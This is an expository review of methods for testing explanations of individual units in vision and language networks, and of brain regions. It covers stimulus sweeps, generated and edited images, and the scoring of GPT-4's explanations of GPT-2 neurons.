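Reusing a set of stimuli lets researchers compare different kinds of unit directly. Gorton tested SAE features from mixed3b with the 2020 curve drawings and found some with nearly the same tuning as the known curve neurons, and others that fill gaps between those neurons.

The comparison works only if the network is the same. At first it was not, because a widely used conversion of InceptionV1 to another software library had slightly altered a normalisation step, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton noticed this when checking the converted model against the original, and fixed it.

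Gorton also looked at one of the layer's "double curve" neurons. The SAE split it mainly into three features, two with a single peak and one that still had two. Gorton suspected that the two-peaked feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty for having many active features. As the penalty rose, the two-peaked feature's maximum activation fell and the single-peaked features' maxima grew. This fits the idea that the neuron mixes two separate curve features. But changing the penalty changes the SAE's training objective, so the trend is weaker evidence about InceptionV1 itself.

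Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples and plots only some of the new curve features. If Fel and colleagues are right that the layer represents orientation continuously, the number of curve features may depend as much on the SAE as on the network.

### Tuning with two tails

Some stimuli lower a unit's value, as curves facing the wrong way do for 3b:379. ReLU outputs zero both for an image that strongly suppresses the unit and for one that merely fails to excite it. Top examples don't show suppression, and neither do the lowest-ranked ones if thousands of images tie at zero, so the researcher has to read the value before ReLU.

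Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, measured how lopsided responses to photographs are by their skewness,

skewness = average of ((x − mean) ÷ standard deviation)³

where x is the response to one image. A value near 2 indicates a single long tail of strong responses, while a value near 0 indicates tails on both sides. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons. For units in ResNet50, another image classifier, read after ReLU, it rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one.

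Gondur and colleagues tested whether images can suppress V4 neurons below their resting level, which low skewness alone doesn't show. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, ran 500,000 photographs through it, and showed the monkeys the ten with the highest predictions and the ten with the lowest. The low-scoring photographs reduced firing below the level for a blank grey screen, even though many were as vivid as the high-scoring ones.

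The lower tail also carries information about the neuron's other responses. Gondur and colleagues trained models on pictures from one or both ends of the range, then tested them on randomly chosen photographs. Models trained only on the exciting pictures predicted responses less well than models trained on both kinds. A hypothesis about a two-tailed unit should therefore state what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it.

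Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, hypothesized what excites and what suppresses each of 205 V4 neurons and 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. For each neuron, a language model described what the 15 most exciting photographs had in common and what the 15 most suppressive ones had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from each description. The suppressive pictures pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images, but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because what suppresses neurons that early in visual processing is hard to describe in words. The responses came from networks trained to imitate the neurons, so the test's reliability depends on how well the networks do this.

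### Features that track position in a line

Numbers are the easiest property of text to vary by degree. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

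The researchers took varied prose, removed the line breaks, and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. They then averaged the activation of each feature from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, over all tokens with the same character count since the last break. Ten features had smooth curves that changed substantially with the count. Each is active over its own range, for example about 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another, and usually two are active at once. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as people's sense of number gets coarser for larger quantities.

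Gurnee and colleagues had found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The differences between them became clear only when the team tested the features on the re-wrapped prose; reading the texts that activated them most strongly had not been enough.

Even these curves can hide differences between features, because they average over lines of different widths. Three features from one dictionary are all active from about 20 to 45 characters, so they would look similar on a curve drawn against character count alone. When the researchers also separated the results by line width, one feature was active at every width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was about to end.

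T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a replication with openly available models, used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters per line. It found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near 62 characters into the line and one in Gemma 2 9B that peaks near 69. In each model, the peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. Automatic labels for the features often left out their connection with position.

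With a single line width, however, the character count determines how much space is left in the line. A peak at 62 characters could equally mean that the feature responds when 88 characters remain. Adding lines of 100 characters would distinguish these explanations, because the peak would stay at 62 if the feature tracks the count and move to 12 if it tracks the space left. The original study used a range of widths, which makes this comparison possible.

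### Doses and numerals

Changing a number in a sentence can also change its meaning while leaving nearly every word in place. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* to test "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make each vector, they had the model write stories about characters who feel a given emotion and averaged the model's activations over the stories. They then subtracted the average across all 171 emotions in the study and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The unit here is the activation along the resulting vector. It can be negative, so its lower tail is visible.

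The researchers put different doses into the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and measured activation along the vectors at the last token before the model's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that as the dose rises to a life-threatening level, activation along the "afraid" vector rises and activation along the "calm" vector falls. A vector that responded only to frightening words should have stayed level, because the template contains none.

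The fall in "calm" is not fully independent evidence, because subtracting the average makes the 171 vectors roughly cancel when added together. A rise along some of them therefore forces a fall along others, although which ones fall is still informative. "Afraid" might also simply rise with larger numbers. A template in which a larger number is good news, such as months of savings left, can test this, since "afraid" should fall as the number grows if it tracks fear.

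In a second template, the user feels great, has just taken either 1000 or 8000 mg, and asks for help getting more. Only one digit differs, and the tone is cheerful in both versions. The early layers showed no clear difference in the emotion vectors at that digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8000 mg, with the largest gap just before the reply. This suggests that the vector's response depends on what the dose means in context rather than on the digit alone.

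*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which covers 17 language models, looked at responses to numbers themselves. To find number neurons, the researchers first ranked neurons by the correlation between activation and number. This was misleading because it found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number increases. For example, if a neuron's activations for the numbers 1 to 9 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, it is clearly tuned to 5, but the correlation is zero because the rise and the fall cancel.

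The researchers then looked for curves that bend downwards and peak inside the tested range. If a parabola p + qn + kn² describes the activation for number n, then k must be negative and −q/(2k) must lie within the range. They found hundreds or thousands of such neurons in every model. Both Gurnee and colleagues and T-Tech avoided the problem by ranking features by how much their average activation varies with position, which works for a curve of any shape.

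A neuron that peaks at 17 might be responding to the digits rather than the quantity, so the researchers repeated the sweep with numbers spelled out as words. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between a peaked neuron's digit curve and its word curve averaged 0.59 to 0.70, but randomly chosen neurons in the same models reached 0.30 to 0.51. The peaked neurons therefore seem to keep some of their tuning across formats, but much less than one would infer from the raw correlations alone.

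### Choosing the sweep and interpreting the curve

The range of a sweep should extend well past the expected peak on both sides. If the Llama feature that peaks near 62 characters were tested only up to 50, its activation would appear to rise steadily with the count. Orientation avoids this problem because a full turn covers every angle, but for doses and counts the researcher has to choose where to stop. The range should also include values at which the hypothesis predicts no response, such as an ordinary dose of a painkiller, so that the curve has a baseline.

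The step has to be smaller than the narrowest response the researcher wants to detect. A step of 5 characters gives about four measurements of a feature active over a range of 20, but a step of 25 could miss it completely. When the width is unknown, a coarse sweep followed by a finer one around any response saves effort. The V4 shapes turn in steps of 45 degrees, while the tuning of Conv2-113 is about 54 degrees wide at half its height, so rotating a single outline would put only one or two measurements on the peak. The many different outlines help make up for this because their corners and hollows lie at different angles.

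When tuning widens with the quantity, as it does for character counts, steps that grow in proportion (10, 20, 40, 80) spread the measurements more evenly over the units than equal steps do. With written numbers, the researcher should also watch for changes of format. Going from 999 to 1000 adds a digit and may change how the model splits the number into tokens, whereas going from 1000 to 8000 does neither.

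Once the sweep is good enough, the shape of the curve helps distinguish between hypotheses, although each shape has more than one possible cause.

| Shape | Hypothesis it supports | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A peak inside the range | The unit responds to a particular value or band of values | Another property is strongest at the middle values |
| A steady rise or fall | The unit responds to the amount | The range ends before the peak, or the curve averages many thresholds |
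| Flat, then a sudden change | The unit responds when the value crosses a limit | The steps are too wide to show a gradual change |

ReLU can also make a steady rise look like a threshold, since the activation stays at zero until the input to ReLU becomes positive. The activation then keeps climbing, whereas a unit that only detects whether a limit has been crossed should soon level off. Reading the value before ReLU usually distinguishes the two cases.

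Averaging can also make a threshold look gradual. Gurnee and colleagues found "break predictor" features that become active only when the next word is too long for the space left in the line. Suppose the next word has 2, 4, 6 or 8 characters, each equally often. With 3 characters left, three of the four words don't fit, so the feature is active 75% of the time. With 5 left it is active 50% of the time, and with 7 left, 25%. Its average activation falls gradually as the space left increases, as if the feature measured the distance to the end of the line. The researchers plotted activation against both the space left and the length of the next word, which shows the boundary between words that fit and words that don't.

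## Testing image units with generated pictures and edited photographs

A program can draw an arc from two numbers, but no similarly simple procedure exists for drawing a curly, dense coat. To test whether a unit responds to such a coat, researchers can give an image generator the phrase "curly dense coat" and measure the unit's activation on the resulting pictures, or they can edit the coat in an existing photograph. Generating is easier because it doesn't require a suitable photograph, but a generated picture of a dog differs from other images in far more than its coat. Comparing a photograph before and after editing better isolates the coat's effect, as long as the edit changes nothing else.

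### Generating pictures from a hypothesis

SIEVE is a five-step method for labelling neurons and checking the labels with generated pictures. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the second-to-last layer of image classifiers, where neurons tend to respond to things people have words for.

1. Select. The researchers run a dataset of photographs through the classifier and divide each neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. A high ratio means that the neuron responds strongly to a few images and weakly to most. They drop neurons whose ratio is below a threshold, usually 10, and keep the 20 most activating images for each of the others.
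2. Cluster. They crop each image to the region that activates the neuron most, then group similar crops. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts should end up with two groups.
3. Hypothesize. CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, compares the crops with every phrase on a preset list. The two phrases with the best average match become the hypotheses for that group.
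4. Generate. The image generator Stable Diffusion makes a set of pictures from each phrase, starting from different random noise each time.
5. Verify. The researchers run the pictures through the classifier and calculate

activation rate = (generated pictures with activation above T) ÷ (all generated pictures)

where T is the value that the neuron exceeds on only 1% of the photographs in the dataset.

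For neuron 162 of the classifier ResNet-18, the top images suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for beards and 0.98 for coats, so Ji and colleagues judged the first label probably wrong and the second correct.

By definition, 1% of ordinary photographs exceed the threshold. Pictures of beards exceeded it 26 times as often, so the low score doesn't mean that beards are irrelevant to the neuron. Some of the generated beards may have been curly, which would explain the higher rate if the neuron responds to curls on any animal. A third set of pictures, of straight beards, could test this explanation.

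The activation rate is a form of sensitivity, measured on generated pictures with a strict threshold, so a label that is too narrow can still score high. If neuron 162 responds to curly coats in general, "poodle" should score about as high as "curly dense coat".

### How much selection raises the score

On ResNet-50, a larger classifier, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in SIEVE's verification step Ji and colleagues calculate the mean rate, discard every label below it, and recalculate the mean over the rest. For example, if four labels have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, discarding the two below the mean of 0.55 raises the mean to 0.85 without improving any label.

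Ji and colleagues also ran SIEVE with some of its steps switched off, which gives a rough idea of what each contributes.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| SIEVE without selection, clustering or verification | 45.6% |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.9% |
| SIEVE without selection | 77.9% |
| SIEVE without clustering | 81.5% |
| Full SIEVE | 86.3% |

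SIEVE leads CLIP-Dissect by 28 points with verification and by 15 without it. The other 13 points come from discarding labels that had already scored poorly on the same measure. Some of the remaining labels may also have scored well by chance because of the pictures used to test them. Testing each one on a new batch would show how much chance raised the scores.

Skipping the initial selection of neurons lowers the full method's rate by about 8 points. If Ji and colleagues scored CLIP-Dissect on every neuron in the layer, part of the 15-point lead also comes from using an easier set of neurons. The rate stays within one point for thresholds from 4 to 12.

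Discarding weak labels is sensible for someone who wants a reliable list. But the 86% applies only to the labels that were kept, so judging how much of the layer SIEVE explains also requires the number of neurons and labels that were dropped.

### Adding control images

Two years earlier, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, had compared generated pictures with ordinary photographs. Their test takes a label from any method, generates 50 pictures of it, and measures the neuron's activation on these and on a large control set, such as the ImageNet validation photographs. It then gives two scores:

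AUC = share of all pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image has the higher activation

MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

*LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method that also generates concept images, describes the AUC as the probability that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random control image. A neuron that responds similarly to both kinds of image should score about 0.5.

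Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on neurons in the final layer of four classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known category. The correct labels had a mean AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49. The neurons also responded slightly more to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same category, but the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

The AUC is more lenient than the activation rate. If every generated picture activates a neuron more strongly than 95% of the control photographs do, but none reaches the top 1%, the AUC is 0.95 and the activation rate is zero. A high AUC also doesn't rule out the most likely confounds, because random photographs rarely contain them. Most ImageNet photographs don't show a dog, so a neuron that responds to any dog would give "curly dense coat" an AUC close to 1.

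A label can score low because the generator depicts it poorly. MILAN, one of the labelling methods that Kopf and colleagues compared, scored close to chance on several networks, but some of its labels were phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard to turn into pictures. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good explanation should be understandable to people. That reply is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", which is clear enough and could well be what a unit responds to.

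### Removing, inserting and covering

The original photograph serves as the control for an edited one. To test neuron 162, a researcher could edit a photograph of a poodle to give it a smooth coat, or edit one of a smooth-coated dog to give it a curly coat.

Occlusion is a cruder kind of removal. The researcher covers one part of the photograph with a plain square, records the activation, and repeats this with the square in new positions until every part has been covered. The positions where activation drops most show which region the unit depends on. Ji and colleagues mention Zeiler and Fergus among the early researchers who perturbed parts of an image to find which regions mattered for a network's predictions.

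Occlusion requires no hypothesis or editing skill, but it locates the important evidence without identifying it. A square over a poodle's flank hides the curls, the colour and part of the dog's outline at once. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two SAE features that activate on nearly identical images and regions, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Covering the pattern would presumably deactivate both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the pattern and change its density.

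Gu and colleagues distinguished such features by editing the model's activations instead of the input image. They raised or lowered the SAE feature inside the model and used a decoder to turn the altered activations into an image, so that a viewer could see what changed. They then tested whether these images helped a language model predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more, a task where guessing would be right half the time. For features from the vision model DINOv3 on a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 73.0% with the most and least activating images alone, and 74.8% when the decoded images were added. On ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly when they were added, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The decoded images seem most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by editing real photographs.

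Removing something from a photograph requires filling the gap with something else. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filling can introduce new concepts. Insertion has a similar problem, because a pasted patch hides whatever was behind it and usually leaves a visible border. One control is to paste in an unrelated patch of the same size, which hides just as much and has a similar border. The concept's effect is then the difference between the unit's responses to the two insertions.

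In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons in a scene classifier with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For each neuron, they searched for the formula whose matching pixels best overlapped with the pixels where the neuron was active. The overlap averaged only 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the best formulas left a lot unexplained.

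Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to create "copy-paste" examples that made the network misclassify pictures. One neuron that favours the prediction "clean room" also seemed to respond to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron seemed to respond to water that isn't blue and favoured "swimming hole". Making the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake.

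In both cases, Mu and Andreas reported the network's prediction but not the neuron's activation. The igloo's effect is consistent with the neuron responding to igloos, but the layer has 512 neurons, and others could have caused the change. Measuring the neuron's activation before and after the edit would have tested the formula directly. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such explanations as causal proof.

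They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Objects that were too small usually left the prediction unchanged. The igloo otherwise worked quite reliably, but a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less consistently. A single failed insertion is weak evidence against a hypothesis, so it makes sense to try several sizes and positions.

### Concept, edit and distractor together

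*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainTRACE, a method that combines generated pictures with edits and a better choice of controls. It tests regions of the human brain, not units in a network. The evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygenation in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The method generates too many pictures to show them all to a volunteer in a scanner, so most of the results are predictions from a model trained on how each person's voxels respond to images.

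For each of 260 concepts, BrainTRACE makes three kinds of picture:

- Concept images, such as people surfing. There are 200 for choosing voxels and 100 more for testing the choice.
- Edited versions of the concept images, in which an image editor removes or replaces the concept and keeps the rest as similar as possible. Each image chosen for editing gets up to ten different edits.
- Distractors, which show things that often accompany the concept but don't include it. For surfing, a language model might suggest a beach, a wave or a man fishing.

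A second model looks at the edits and distractors and rejects any that still contain the concept. BrainTRACE then calculates two scores:

distractor score = mean response to concept images − mean response to the 10 strongest distractors

edit score = average over concept images of (response to the image − response to its strongest edit)

The specificity score is the average of the two. It is demanding because it compares the concept with the distractors and edits that come closest to matching it. A region that responds to waves will respond to a wave without a surfer, so it will probably score below zero for "surfing" even if it responds weakly to the other distractors.

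Golbari and colleagues applied this test to regions that an earlier method, MindSimulator, had chosen because their voxels responded strongly to photographs of a concept. For the first volunteer, 73.4% of the regions had a specificity score below zero. One was a supposed surfing region, which Golbari and colleagues think responds to water, the presence of people or body posture.

For MindSimulator's 50 best concepts, averaged over four volunteers, the edit score was 0.23 and the distractor score was −0.44. Removing the concept lowered the predicted response on average, even measured against the strongest edit, but the strongest distractors produced more response than the concept itself. Most of the failures in these regions therefore probably came from the distractors, and a test with edits alone would have missed them.

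The scoring can also give a negative score to a region that prefers the concept. Suppose a region's responses to 90 distractors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its mean response to the concept is 1. The ten strongest distractor responses will average about 1.7, so the distractor score is about −0.7, even though the region responds more to the concept than to most distractors. A negative score is good evidence that the region isn't specific to the concept, but weaker evidence that it has no preference for it.

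When BrainTRACE chose voxels by specificity instead, 38.7% of the 260 concepts passed on new images and 23% failed. It proposed no region for the rest, because their specificity scores were already negative on the images used to choose the voxels. More than a third of the regions it proposed therefore failed. Some of these failures involved concepts such as "sky" and "reflection", which often still appeared in the distractors.

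The edited pictures were never shown in the scanner, so the edit scores rest entirely on predictions. If the prediction model has learned to associate surfing with water, it could predict a response to water that the brain doesn't have. Distractors among the photographs that volunteers did see offer a partial check, and on those BrainTRACE's 50 best regions scored 0.71, against 0.27 for MindSimulator's. The same design would be easier to interpret with an image classifier, because researchers can measure a unit's activation directly on every picture. It also needs little computation, as the roughly 1,000 pictures for one concept and the search for its region took about two hours on a single graphics processor.

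### Units that respond when something is missing

All these tests look for a concept that raises activation. Hesse and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a neuron is more active when a concept is absent. In their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if

activation with the concept present < activation with the concept absent

and the rest of the image stays the same. The curve detector 3b:379 fits this definition for curves facing the wrong way, which lower its value before ReLU.

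A neuron that responds to a concept's absence needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept. It also needs something to make it active when the concept is missing, such as a positive weight from another detector. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a detector of red and blue pixels and a negative weight from a detector of green ones. Its average value was 0.22 on images without a green pixel and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added one.

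Top examples for this output would show red and blue pixels, but they wouldn't show that green has any effect. In general, the images that most activate a neuron lack the concept that suppresses it, but they also lack countless other things. Generated pictures don't reliably reveal suppression either, because the activation rate is near zero both for concepts that suppress the neuron and for concepts that have no effect on it.

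The images that give a neuron its lowest activations before ReLU can suggest what suppresses it. To confirm that a concept suppresses the neuron, a researcher has to add the concept to an image that activates the neuron and see whether activation falls, or remove it from an image that contains it and see whether activation rises.

Hesse and colleagues ran the insertion test on every channel in the last layers of two networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they pasted a small patch into a random corner of each of the 100 images that activated it most. The patch was either random or a piece of a photograph, chosen because the piece activated the channel especially strongly or weakly.

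| Patch | VGG19, mean activation | ResNet-50, mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches lowered activation only a little, so the border and the hidden corner can't explain the large drop from the least activating patches. In ResNet-50, the least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random ones for 2,036 of 2,048 channels. Some channels responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. One responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by Leonbergers, a larger breed. This suppression may help the network distinguish the two breeds.

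The count of 2,036 probably overstates how common strong suppression is. The researchers picked the patches for their low activation and averaged each channel over all positions in the image. A patch can therefore lower the average by having a very low value in its own corner, without weakening the response to a Border Collie elsewhere in the image. Comparing the activation at the dog's position before and after pasting the patch would separate the two effects.

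Hesse and colleagues used the same experiment to test whether "NOT" in Mu and Andreas's formulas indicates suppression. If blue suppresses a neuron whose formula includes "NOT blue", pasting in a blue patch should lower the neuron's activation. Patches showing the concepts after "NOT" had almost no effect beyond that of random patches. In VGG19, for the channels with such a formula, mean activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with the "NOT" patches. In these formulas, "NOT" means that the neuron was inactive where the concept appeared in the dataset, which can happen without the concept suppressing the neuron.

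Suppression also makes removal edits harder to interpret. If an editor replaces a human face with an animal's face and activation drops, the human face may have excited the unit, or the animal's face may have suppressed it. BrainTRACE partly guards against this by making several edits of each image and counting only the one with the highest response. This prevents a single suppressive replacement from creating a positive edit score, but the score could still be positive if every replacement suppresses the unit.

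## Testing explanations of language units on newly written sentences

A hypothesis about a unit in a language model is easy to test on new inputs, because writing a sentence about days of the week takes far less work than making a convincing picture of a curly coat. Language models can write both the hypotheses and the test sentences. The largest early collection of hypotheses came from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

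### How Bills and colleagues scored explanations

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation printed next to each token. GPT-4 replied with an explanation such as "days of the week".

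To score the explanation, GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It received the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between actual activations a and simulated activations s over all the tokens:

score = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (s − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are averages. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the score, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right. The products also give the strongest activations the most weight.

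Many neurons are active so rarely that a handful of random excerpts would contain no activity to predict. For this reason, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, usually five of each.

Most scores were low. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed them for 400 of the neurons and got a mean of 0.160. A rule that ignores the explanation gives a higher mean correlation, 0.227. It predicts 1 for every token in a neuron's five top excerpts, which the published files list first, and 0 for every token in the rest. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it cannot have used this rule, but the comparison shows that a score around 0.2 is weak evidence for an explanation.

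The same rule would do badly on a neuron that responds to single words. If a neuron is active on one token in each of the five top excerpts and nowhere else, only 5 of the 640 tokens are active, and marking all 320 tokens in the top excerpts gives a correlation of only about 0.09. To score 0.8 on such a neuron, the simulator has to identify which words activate it.

OpenAI's shorter account, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these explanations cover most of each neuron's "top-activating behavior". The account also warns that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

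### Two sets of test sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the high-scoring explanations remain accurate on new text. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, which make up about the top 0.6% of the collection. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on a string of text if and only if the string belongs to the concept.

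The concept "years between 2000 and 2003" covers the strings "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", as well as "the year before 2002" and an unlimited number of other phrases. Nobody can test them all, so the researchers used a short list for each concept. They needed two sets of sentences, one to test sensitivity and one to test selectivity.

1. Concept sentences. GPT-3.5 lists 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and writes a sentence around each one. The researchers run the sentences through GPT-2 XL and take the neuron's highest activation on the tokens of the phrase.
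2. Activating text. The researchers search a large collection of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decides whether each string fits the explanation.

GPT-3.5 is unreliable on explanations about spelling because it doesn't directly see the letters in a token, so a small program made the decision for those explanations. The researchers also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the ones that were wrong or ambiguous.

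From the two sets, they calculated three quantities:

precision = (concept strings that activate the neuron) ÷ (all concept strings)

recall = (concept strings that activate the neuron) ÷ (all strings that activate the neuron)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Huang and colleagues use "precision" to mean sensitivity and "recall" to mean selectivity, following the same convention as Oikarinen and colleagues.

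### What the test found

The 300 explanations had a mean sensitivity of 0.64, a mean selectivity of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. On average, about 36% of the concept phrases did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that did activate it were outside the concept. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a higher sensitivity (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

The explanations are still much better than nothing. When the researchers paired each explanation with a randomly chosen neuron, F1 was 0.00.

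Selectivity again depends on the choice of inputs, in this case on how much activating text the researchers collected. Suppose 13 of 20 concept sentences activate a neuron. If the second set adds 13 activating strings from outside the concept, selectivity is 0.50. If it adds 26, the same neuron's selectivity falls to 0.33.

Across the 300 explanations, the correlation between F1 and the GPT-4 score was −0.1, barely distinguishable from zero at this sample size. Among explanations that score at least 0.8, the score therefore barely predicts how well an explanation will do on new sentences. The score could still be useful over a wider range. All 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation can vanish over such a narrow range even if explanations that score 0.9 are much better than those that score 0.1.

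Huang and colleagues give examples of the errors:

| Explanation | Concept text, neuron active | Concept text, neuron inactive | Other text, neuron active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for" | "Philadelphia is where the Declaration" |
| Years, specifically four-digit years | "in 1959" | "in 2003" | "revamp the website" |
| Color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | "she opened her own bakery" |
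| Reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | "gave the doorknob a twist" |

The explanation "days of the week" turned out to be wrong. The neuron also responded consistently to internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that days and websites share, as in "on Thursday" and "on Facebook". If the table shows the same neuron, this pattern cannot be the full description, because "every Wednesday evening" activated it without an "on". It would help to test four short sentences containing "on Thursday", "Thursday" without "on", "on Facebook", and "Facebook" without "on".

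GPT-4's explanation for another neuron was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and then replaced each adjective with its opposite, here "drastic". The neuron's activations had similar distributions on both sets. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small, or to any adjective in that position. Testing a third version with an adjective unrelated to size, such as "unexpected", could show which.

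The researchers examined 100 explanations whose neurons also responded to text outside the concept. In at least six, the other text included opposites, such as "above" for a neuron explained as "below". In most cases, the other text was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, so GPT-4 had described only one of the neuron's concepts. These neurons resemble the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

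### How a half-wrong explanation gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues give a small example of why a high GPT-4 score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about 2001, which is half of the concept, so sensitivity is 0.5.

The five top excerpts all contain "2000". The simulator marks it as active, which is correct. The mistake can only show up if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If a fraction p of ordinary excerpts contain "2001", then the probability that at least one of the five random ones does is

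1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p = 0.001, this probability is about 0.5%, so the explanation gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. The researchers would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of seeing "2001" at least once. In a test with 20 newly written concept sentences, about ten would include "2001".

This calculation ignores the top excerpts, which might also contain "2001", since a text that mentions one year often mentions the next. The real chance of encountering "2001" is therefore higher than 0.5%. Even so, the score is insensitive to this error, because the error is rare in ordinary text and a single instance lowers the score only slightly. If the neuron is equally active on one token in each of the five top excerpts, and the simulator correctly marks those five but also marks one "2001", the score drops from 1 to about 0.91. Two false marks lower it to 0.84, and three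 lower it to below 0.8.

### Objections to the test

Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as a response, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the five strongest excerpts for each neuron. If a neuron's activation reached 10 on weekdays and 0.2 on "Philadelphia", the weaker response would hardly affect the correlation, but the test would count it as a full error. An explanation could therefore describe the neuron's strong responses correctly and still have low selectivity.

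This objection does not apply to sensitivity. Raising the threshold above zero could only lower sensitivity, and 36% of the concept phrases already failed to reach zero. The threshold probably accounts for part of the low selectivity, but some of the responses outside the concept were strong, including those to the opposites of "small" and "minor". If slight positive activations were everywhere, randomly chosen neurons should also have matched some of the explanations by chance, but their F1 was 0.00. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds would show how much of the low selectivity is due to the threshold.

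Another objection is that the explanations are too vague to test. More than 30% of those in the full collection contain the phrase "related to", and many name a broad category followed by a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether that explanation predicts a response to a question mark. Sensitivity falls if the tester includes question marks and the neuron doesn't respond to them, while selectivity falls if the tester leaves them out and the neuron does respond.

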